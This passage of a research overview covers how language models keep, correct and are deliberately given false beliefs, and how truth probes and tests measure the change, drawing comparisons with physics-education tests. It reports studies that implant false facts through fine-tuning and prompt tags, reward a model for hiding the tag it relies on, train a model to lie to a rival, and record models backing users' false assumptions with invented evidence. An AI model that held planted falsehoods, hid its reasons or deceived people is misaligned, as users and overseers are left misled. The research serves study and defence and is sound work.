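The timing supports this reading. Before the correction, the misled models still chose the true capital on 81% to 94% of boards. Their performance in the game collapsed only after training switched to correcting the false capitals. Each false capital in this experiment was also the real capital of another country on the list, so the correction had to rearrange 11 connected facts at once, which may have made the damage worse. A person who reads that a closet was empty suffers no similar damage and can still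 reason well about closets.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their accuracy on boards fell from 89% to 83%. The misled models did worse than the clean ones in some runs and better in others. A model with a common misconception has usually been trained on the truth as well, so this experiment is closer to correcting a real misconception. Tian and Rizoiu warn against attributing the whole difference to the true statements, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

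In this second experiment, the corrected models showed a trace of the old falsehood. When the prompt explicitly told the models to use the false capital, the corrected ones did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models. The corrected models also preferred the true capital less strongly. This is more like a surviving belief, though following an instruction to use a claim is very different from relying on it unprompted.

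These findings need to be replicated. The researchers planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, but in six of the nine combinations the models couldn't play the game well enough even before they were trained on false information. In two of the others, some clean models also did badly after correction, so the losses could not be attributed to the false information. The striking result therefore rests on one small model, one kind of fact and three runs.

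### The arson story without its number

*Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, by the same researchers, gives a real-world example of the effect in people. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people for various offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Some people kept blaming arson even after fact-checkers had debunked the claims.

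Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, and asked it to summarise or comment on the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers contained the number 183. The rest contained 13, 18 or 133, so searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

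The researchers wrote passages that changed either the number or the story, but not both, to separate the two. Each row of the table summarises 12 answers.

| Number in the training text | Wording in the training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 | charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose | 0% | 42% |
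| 183 | arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The models learned the number and the accusation separately. Even with the accurate text, only 1 of the 12 answers in the first row had the whole claim right.

Tian and Rizoiu compare the bushfire result to how people remember the gist of what they read. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people store exact details separately from the general meaning, or gist, and the gist lasts longer. A reader of the Facebook posts might remember weeks later that police had arrested a lot of arsonists, but not how many.

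The comparison fits the accusation better than it fits the number. A person who remembered the gist of the posts would be unlikely to say that police had arrested 13 people, because the point of the story was that there were so many arrests. The model seems to have retained the link between the fires and arrests for arson, but not that the number of arrests was large.

In another test, the false posts made errors more common, but a vague memory of a large number can't fully explain those errors. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires and checked whether each answer was above 50 and above 100. As training went on, the models trained on the false posts went from saying 183 in 22 of 48 answers to saying it in 3, but their share of wrong results rose from 81% to 90%. Most of the answers that had been 183 became 133, which could suggest that the models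 remembered the scale of the number. However, models trained on neutral text often said 133 too, and their share of wrong results rose from 57% to 71%.

The researchers did not correct these bushfire models, so the results are evidence about what a model keeps from a false story before any retraction. They do suggest that a correction could fail if a developer restored the right number but left the accusation alone. The model would then be like the one in the second row of the table, which was given the true figure of 24 and still reported arrests for arson.

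## Supplying the correct information with the question

A developer who wants a model to explain the tossed coin correctly can put a page from a physics textbook in the prompt instead of changing the weights. This avoids the damage that training and editing can do. But the weights still contain what the model learned in pretraining, and the page may contradict it.

### How a page and the weights compete

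The model doesn't look up its own answer, read the page and then compare the two. It makes a single prediction of the next token, and both sources affect it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes the effect of a document c on an answer a to a question q as a change from one probability to another:

$$P_\theta(a \mid q) \;\longrightarrow\; P_\theta(a \mid q, c)$$

Inside the model, some parts mainly recall what the weights hold and others mainly copy from the prompt. All of them contribute to a score z for each possible next token, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores:

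$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

If recall adds 3 to the score for "Paris", a false document adds 5 to the score for "Rome", and nothing else differs, then "Rome" is about seven times (e²) as likely as "Paris".

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026), however, cites work on real models in which attention heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured the prompt switched roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly. Switching off one head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model rely on either source.

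### The first measurements

Early studies seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their original answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the passages, because when only one name is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer.

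In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both directions. They asked six models 1,294 questions, with and without a document, and altered the answer in some of the documents.

| Model | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong | Followed a false document when its own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
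| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

Models were less likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a high probability, or when the document's answer was far from theirs. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug (the reference answer was 30 mg). It followed a document that gave 45 mg but not one that gave 300 mg.

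Some of the questions need checking. One published example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which would require an impossible average speed of over 700 kilometres an hour.

### How readily newer models follow a document

Jeripity Venkata gave five newer models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and put a sentence with a false answer before each one. In one version, the prompt also included the answer the model had given without that sentence. The table shows how often the models switched to the false answer.

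| Model | Its own answer had been wrong | Its own answer had been right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 78% |

The supplied answers were all false, so the first column is only indirect evidence of how often these models would accept a true correction. It suggests that most of them would accept one nearly every time. But only Llama was reliably more likely to keep its original answer when that answer had been right than when it had been wrong.

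Someone who writes "The director is X. Who directed the film?" may simply want X as the answer, and another of Jeripity Venkata's tests supports this reading. All five models gave the document's false answer every time when told to use only the document. When told instead that the document might contain errors and to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama still gave it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%.

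Longer and more realistic passages are harder for a model to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with a passage and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 72% when the contradiction was implausible. They took their idea of plausibility partly from Posner and colleagues, who made it a condition for students to accept a new concept. But the questions came from collections that allow more than one acceptable answer, so a changed answer was not necessarily wrong.

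### A true page can still mislead

Documents go out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, such as whether to give beta blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. It then showed models the old guidance alongside questions they had answered correctly without it.

In medicine, one outdated document changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, though that test may have included the same instruction. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, but this figure doesn't separate answers the document corrected from answers that were already right.

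Ahmed and colleagues also kept the old document the same and changed only the supposed date of the question. This had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Such a prompt resembles a refutation text, which also states the conflict explicitly.

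A page can also be true but about something else, as when a question about a child's dose is supplied with a page on the adult dose. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer unaided. False passages led them to the wrong answer 75% of the time, and true passages that didn't apply to the question did so 29% of the time. One model accounted for much of the 29%, and the other five averaged 21%.

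Examples may be more persuasive than statements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models a pseudoscientific rule and several worked examples that followed it, then asked a question about the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the false rule's answer 40% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 82%. In tests on a family of smaller models, removing the examples helped about four times as much as removing the statement of the rule. Models understandably follow examples, since examples usually show what the user wants.

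Models may resist retrieved documents about facts that change over time, although retrieval would seem most useful for these facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata, who measured changeability by the number of edits to a database entry, found no such effect among mostly stable facts, so the result may depend on the kind of fact.

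### Does it help to reason first?

A model that reasons before it answers could compare the supplied passage with what it knows, but there is little good evidence that it does. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that impossible statistics influenced four models almost exactly as much as valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned first. Sun and colleagues found that asking models to write out their reasons made them rely more on the passage.

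A second paper, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The written reasoning for the two answers was nearly as similar as when the answer stayed the same. In one case, a document falsely called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, Claude recalled that he was an astronomer, had co-discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted "politician" once and rejected it once. The similarity score is a crude measure, since two passages that differ only by the word "not" can score as almost identical.

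Getting the model to state its own knowledge separately seems more promising. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave models false information on questions the models could answer unaided. A Qwen model gave the right answer 8% of the time and a Llama model 12%, though Llama more often declined to answer than gave a wrong answer. Pham Van and Tran then built a system that has the model write notes about what it knows and estimates how reliable each note is, and the figures rose to 67% and 32%. The system also takes into account how often documents are expected to be right, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

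That expectation matters because a disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{document right} \mid E)}{P(\text{model right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{document right})}{P(\text{model right})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{document right})}{P(E \mid \text{model right})}$$

where every probability is for cases in which the two disagree, and E is any further evidence. Suppose that the document is usually right four times as often as the model. If this page turns out to be a joke in a forum, and that is 20 times more likely when the model is right, the odds become five to one in the model's favour. In 2024 a search engine that failed to make this kind of judgment advised people to put glue in their pizza sauce.

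AdaCAD gives a document more influence the more it disagrees with the model's own answer. Pham Van and Tran found that the disagreement was about the same size whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. When Llama was given false information on questions it could answer unaided, AdaCAD raised Llama's rate of wrong answers from 20% to 70%.

### When a reason is withdrawn

Some corrections only remove a reason for a belief. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models can then work out what the remaining evidence supports.

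The researchers' simplest task has three candidates, A, B and C, with scores such as 7, 9 and 5. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. They tell the model that B has priority, and it chooses B. They then withdraw that statement and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score and the answer should change.

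Ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, all chose correctly at first. The table shows their average accuracy after the withdrawal.

| Correct response to the withdrawal | Answering directly | After brief written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| Change the answer | 93.1% | 91.8% |

The 93.1% may not reflect successful correction, because a model could score 100% on those cases by always dropping its first choice and taking the best of the others. A model that did this would score zero when the answer should stay the same. The models seem to have done this to some extent. In some of the written reasoning, a model left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two, as if that candidate had been disqualified.

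Readers of the warehouse story kept using a claim after it was withdrawn, whereas these models often gave up a conclusion that still had good support. Similarly, a student who says that only gravity acts on the coin might abandon that answer after hearing that the reason given for it was wrong.

Results varied widely around the average. Qwen3 14B kept the right answer in 17% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B kept it in 91% and, when the answer needed to change, changed it correctly in 97%. On two logic tests, the models were again worse at keeping answers than at changing them, but on a test of tracking events in stories, they were slightly worse at changing them.

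Repeating the question right after withdrawing a reason may also hint that the answer has changed. Park and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, or people, who might take the same hint.

When five of the models were told to review the remaining evidence, their accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by 9 percentage points on the simple task, but by an average of only 3 points across all four tasks. Fine-tuning on the simple task raised accuracy on that task to about 99%, while the average gains on the other tests were 2 to 6 points. A developer who tells a model to disregard a source should therefore check both the answers that should change and those that should stay the same because they have other support.

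### Errors that models recognise but don't admit

Sometimes a model already has the information it needs to correct itself. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", yet say she was born in Chicago when asked separately. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers of this kind from three small models and let each model continue writing after its answer. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

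To find out why, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on true and false answers to other questions. The probes were poor at telling whether these new answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. When the model answered, its internal state often represented the wrong answer as true, even though the model could give the facts that contradicted it. Similarly, the physics students could state Newton's laws but didn't see how they applied to the question.

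The researchers also changed this state directly. They took the average activations after correct answers, subtracted the average after wrong ones, and called the difference v. They then changed the model's activations h at the end of an answer:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. Adding αv almost stopped the models from taking answers back. Subtracting it made them take back more than 70%, but these included correct answers, so the method shows what drives the behaviour without offering a remedy. The study left out reasoning models, which interrupt and correct themselves far more often.

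### Questions that contain a mistake

Users often build a false claim into a question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests, from neutral questions to demands for an article with citations, and gave them to models from 2025. Models that reasoned first were slightly more accurate, but still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims.

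Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. About 12% of the replies contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article. Someone who asks for an article supporting a claim is also asking for one-sided writing. The researchers suspect that models treat a user's assumption as a sign of the answer the user wants, and that training them to reach one final answer makes them too decisive, but the study didn't test either explanation.

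Models also fail to correct false statements in more ordinary requests. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared asking seven models whether a statement was true with asking them for search terms or academic papers about it. Most of the models objected to false statements less often when the user wanted sources, and less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. A model can suggest search terms without judging the statement, so it may never use the correct information it has learned.

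The study also had 300 people rate false statements before and after reading a model's reply, to test whether objections worked. Among English and German speakers, only replies that plainly called the statement wrong reliably lowered its rating. Even after those replies, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate just 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed reliably only after replies that mixed agreement with an indirect objection. The models' replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, with two or three lines of objection, so many readers may have missed the correction, which a refutation text puts near the start.

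Starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" made it object to false statements more often. Some models objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true, but some also objected to true statements.

### The open-book examination

A student in an open-book examination can answer questions without having learned the material, and a correct document in the prompt helps a model in much the same way. The student may remember some of the material afterwards, but the model's weights do not change. Slocum and colleagues also found that, when challenged, a model abandons a belief supplied in the prompt more easily than one trained in with many documents.

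The student has to find the right page, and a misconception can misdirect the search. Someone who believes in the upward force on the coin may look up how strong it is. A model may make the same mistake in a search query, or not search at all because nothing in the task seems to need checking.

The ClashEval figures give a rough idea of how reliable the pages have to be. Consider only questions on which either the document or the model is right, but not both. Let f be the share on which the document is right, a the chance that the model follows a correct document, and b the chance that it keeps its own correct answer against a false one. The document improves accuracy when

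$$a f + b(1-f) > 1-f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f > \frac{1-b}{1+a-b}$$

For Claude Opus, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.59, the document needs to be right in more than about 31% of these disagreements. The threshold is 43% for GPT-4o and 50% for a model that follows every document. A less reliable collection is therefore worth using if the model can reject bad documents.

Retrieval is enough when the developer has good reason to trust the page containing the answer, the question leads the search to that page, and nobody needs the model to know the answer later. A company's current prices and the latest dosing guidance meet these conditions if someone keeps the documents up to date. The coin misconception meets them only when the question is plainly about forces. A request for a juggling game is unlikely to prompt a search for Newton's laws, so the model would have to write the game using whatever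 idea of motion its weights contain.

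## Tests that separate shallow from deep correction

In 1990 the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur read Halloun and Hestenes's finding that a semester of lectures barely changes students' ideas about force. He recalls in *Peer Instruction* (Mazur, 1997) that he doubted this applied to his own students, who did well on hard problems and rated his course highly. He gave them the same test, and one student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on these simple questions than on a midterm exam about much harder material.

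Mazur then began setting two questions on the same topic in one exam. In a pair from 1991, the conventional question asked students to calculate a current and a voltage in a circuit with two batteries and three resistors. The conceptual question asked how the brightness of each of three identical light bulbs in series would change when a switch closed and let the current bypass one of them. Most physicists would call the conceptual question easier, but students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the bulbs. About 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs than on the calculation, and only 9% did the reverse. Some got full marks for the calculation and zero for the bulbs.

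Mazur concluded that students can solve standard problems by following memorised recipes. A single pair of questions would be weak evidence for this, because no two questions test exactly the same thing, but many similar pairs gave the same result that semester.

### The Force Concept Inventory

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced what became the best-known test of this kind. The test has 29 multiple-choice questions about force and motion, none of which needs a calculation. The wrong options are mostly common misconceptions, and the paper lists 28 misconceptions with the options that suggest each. One question is about the forces in a head-on collision between a heavy truck and a small car.

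| Option | Misconception it suggests |
|---|---|
| The truck exerts the greater force | Greater mass means greater force |
| The car exerts the greater force | (none listed) |
| Neither exerts a force, and the car gets smashed because it is in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
| Only the truck exerts a force | Greater mass means greater force |
| Both exert the same force | (correct answer) |

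Hestenes and colleagues say that errors on the test are usually more informative than correct answers. A student may pick the right option for the wrong reason, so the researchers advise against giving much weight to any one question. They suggest that a student who scores about 80% or more is reasoning with Newton's ideas.

### Normalised gain

Comparing two classes is difficult if one starts with higher scores, because it has less room to improve. Physics teachers therefore often use the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

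$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100 - \text{pre}}$$

Here "pre" and "post" are the average percentage scores before and after the course. Hestenes and colleagues report that scores rose from 27% to 48% in regular high school classes in Arizona and from 52% to 63% in a course at Arizona State University. The school classes gained 21 of a possible 73 points (g = 0.29), and the university course gained 11 of a possible 48 (g = 0.23). Although the school classes gained nearly twice as many points, both groups achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement.

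In *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, Hake (1998) collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, had an average g of 0.23, and none reached 0.3. The 48 interactive courses, in which students worked on activities and got immediate feedback from each other or from teachers, averaged 0.48, and none reached 0.7. Across all the courses, g barely correlated with scores before the course, which makes it a fairer basis for comparison than the number of points gained.

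Hake had asked teachers to send in their results, and he points out that this favours courses that went well. So he claims only that interactive teaching can do much better than lectures, and doesn't estimate how well the average course does. Teachers also chose their own methods, so the more enthusiastic ones may have chosen interactive teaching. The gap was about as large between courses at the same college, so differences between colleges can't explain all of it. Seven of the interactive courses still had a g below 0.3, apparently because teachers had trouble carrying out the methods.

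A class average also hides some of what the test can detect. If half the class switched from one misconception about the truck to another, g would not change. And a test at the end of the course can't show whether the new ideas last.

### Seven tests of a corrected model

A developer who tests a corrected model only on the question used in training could be misled as Mazur was. Suppose a small language model has learned the misconception that an upward force acts on a rising coin, and a developer has then trained it on the correct idea. The table shows how seven tests would apply to this model, again ignoring air resistance.

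| Test | Example | What a pass would show | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What forces act on a coin after it leaves the hand? | The model can give the correct answer, at least in these words | The training has not reliably changed even the answer |
| Implied question | Two balls are moving straight up, one twice as fast. Which loses speed more quickly? (Neither.) | The correction extends beyond coins and the word "force" | The model may have learned only a sentence about coins |
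| Decision | Write the code for a juggling game | The model can act on the correct idea without a reminder | The model doesn't use the idea here, or can't do the task |
| Challenge | "Something must be pushing the coin up, or it would fall at once." | The answer survives a bad argument | The model gives up the answer when a user objects |
| Limits on reasoning | Ask for an immediate answer, then for one with long reasoning | The answer doesn't depend on how long the model reasons | If only the quick answer is wrong, the old idea may still come first. If only the reasoned one is wrong, other beliefs may be leading the model back to it |
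| Later training | Fine-tune the model on film reviews, then repeat the other tests | The correction survives some unrelated training | The correction is fragile, even if the old answer has not returned |
| Internal reading | Apply a truth probe to "The rising coin has an upward force on it" | The model represents the misconception much as it does other false statements | The model may still represent it as true, or the probe may be detecting something else |

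The developer should give the model each test both before and after the correction. Code for a falling ball is so common online that a model might copy a correct version while still giving the wrong answer about the coin. The model would then pass the juggling game test before the correction, so passing it afterward would not show that the correction had worked.

A question about what a belief implies is most informative if the training text never answered it. The developer could leave basketballs out of the documents and then ask about basketballs. A model may also make a bad decision for reasons unrelated to the belief, since several models couldn't play the capital game well even before anyone had misled them. To check for this, the developer can give the model a similar task that depends on something it has always known.

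A model that never changes its answer would pass the challenge, so the developer should also object to some of its real mistakes and check that it changes those answers. Another test limits reasoning. Psychologists hurry people to see whether an old answer still comes to mind first, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is making it answer without writing out any reasoning.

### What a truth probe detects

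A truth probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. A common measure of its performance is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

A high score doesn't establish that the probe detects truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why with a game in which a model knows a secret digit, 0 or 1. It has to report the digit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite digit to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe's scores for them must satisfy

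$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there despite the first probe's low score. However, the second probe had more training data, including labelled examples of the lies. The prompt also stated the digit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

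The developer with the coin has a similar problem. On ordinary physics questions, the true answer is also the one the model's training encouraged. The probe's training data should therefore include cases where the two differ, such as a request to answer as a student with the misconception would.

If the developer retrains the probe after the correction, a change in its scores may come from the probe and not from the model. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a prompt on a single model. For one version, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while an unchanged probe trained on a different version had 0.986. Both had been perfect on conversations with allies. But an unchanged probe may also be unreliable, because fine-tuning may alter how a model represents truth. The developer should probably report results from both probes.

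Probes may also fail to carry over to new kinds of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, generally worked on others, such as logic or events in fiction, but were close to guessing, at about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. Training a probe on all the kinds together solved this, so the model's activations did contain the information. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes carried over to negated statements on all six topics tested in Llama 3.1 70B, but on none of them in the older and much smaller Llama 2 7B.

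Even a probe that works in every subject may detect something the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along a direction that separated true from false across subjects, its answers got slightly worse. Pushing along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers. A probe might therefore classify the coin statement correctly while the model's explanation of the coin depends on something else.

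### When the measures disagree

Researchers can also measure belief by the probabilities that a model assigns to multiple-choice options. This is quick and can reveal a partial change, but the options supply answers that the model might not have produced on its own. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but someone has to judge what the answers mean.

Multiple-choice and free-answer tests can disagree in either direction. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* discusses an experiment in which a model had a false claim only in its system prompt. The model scored fairly high on multiple-choice measures of belief in the claim and lower on free answers. The post argues that this counts against the multiple-choice measures, because a claim in a prompt isn't the kind of belief they were meant to detect. The models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained gave false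 free answers but favoured the true options in multiple choice.

Averaging such measures would hide the most useful information. If a corrected model names the right forces in multiple choice but draws the extra arrow in a free response, the correction depends on the format of the question, much as the success of Mazur's students depended on the form of the circuit problem.

### Beliefs placed in the prompt

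A 2026 experiment compared several of these measures. Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each claim, so Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They also included ordinary requests with an empty tag or no tag, and some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

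The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that treat the claim as true without mentioning the tag or the prompt. An answer that includes "the provided facts state" doesn't count, because the model is reporting what it was told. Mazur's student drew the same distinction by asking whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or according to the student's own way of thinking.

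On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 9%. It rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase beyond 100. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made them easier. On claims from two public datasets, belief rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, accepted about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of the time did it do so without mentioning the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

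The trained model's belief in false claims weakened when a user challenged it. In one test, a user asked whether a claim was accurate, then told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The trained model kept to the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim resisted these challenges better.

To look inside the model, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the activations in a middle layer are pointing towards. For each layer l, the lens has a matrix J that approximates how a change in the activations h at that layer would affect the final layer. The model's own output weights U then turn the result into a score for each word:

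$$\text{word scores} = U \cdot \text{norm}(J_l\,h_l)$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before it produces any word. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts just after the model had read the tag.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
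|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, the last model does not distinguish false claims in the tag from true ones. But training also reduced the count for false statements in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Either the model had become more likely to accept whatever its prompt stated, or the lens had become worse at detecting doubt. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

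The lens also failed to predict which beliefs would last. The trained model abandoned about half the claims under pressure, and the number of falsity words, such as "wrong", was unrelated to which ones it abandoned. A user may therefore be able to talk the model out of a belief even when no such words appear.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag, even in its reasoning. The belief rate measures almost exactly this behavior, so a higher rate after this training is weaker evidence of belief.

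Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a model that believes a claim leaves the tag unmentioned 90% of the time, and one that merely follows instructions does so 10% of the time. Silence about the tag then favours belief by

$$\frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{believes})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{follows})} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} = 9$$

If rewards teach both kinds of model to stay silent 95% of the time, the score rises but the ratio falls to 1, so the score no longer distinguishes believing from following.

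Early versions of the training failed in similar ways. One reward gave partial credit for mentioning the prompt indirectly. The share of answers that followed the claim reached 95%, but on direct questions about new claims, 78% to 93% of those answers cited the prompt. In another run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning, and its measured belief reached 100%.

The final version did better on several kinds of questions it had not trained on, and it stuck to false claims under pressure in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. It did slightly worse on questions that assumed the true version. Sutradhar and Roger say the rewards may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes the false claims.

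Physics teachers protect their tests for a similar reason. Wells and Swackhamer, who had helped write the Force Concept Inventory, avoided teaching to it in their own classes. *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a page on PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, lets only high school and college staff download the test. A developer can keep test questions out of the training data, but should also keep some types of test out of training entirely. For example, if the training rewards good answers to objections, the juggling game becomes better evidence than the model's answers to objections.

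### A control group with the same training

A semester of ordinary lectures produced an average g of 0.23 in Hake's survey, so it would be wrong to credit interactive teaching with all of its 0.48. Fine-tuning can likewise change a model's scores whatever the text is about. The developer therefore needs a control model that starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of updates, on documents of the same length and style about something else, such as lenses. The effect of the correction is then

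$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{corrected}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If the corrected model goes from 30% to 70% on implied questions and the control goes from 30% to 45%, the correction accounts for 25 of the 40 points gained.

Tests of a model's internal activations need a comparison with neutral text as much as tests of its answers do. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that training five models on wrong answers made it easier for probes to distinguish their activations under honest and dishonest conditions, with AUROCs rising by 0.16 to 0.28. However, the paper notes that the probes may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning itself. *What happens when you train models on false facts* included a comparison with neutral text and found that training on false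 facts made true and false statements harder to separate. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the probes were separating different things, but only the second study can attribute the change to the false content.

The control also helps to explain side effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including orrenite, a mineral they had made up. The original model gave such inventions an average 0.8% probability of being real. This rose to 34% after training on documents about a single false claim, and to 12% in the model trained to believe the tag. They didn't train a model on equally confident documents about true claims, so it is unclear whether the falsehoods caused the increase or the confident style alone would have.
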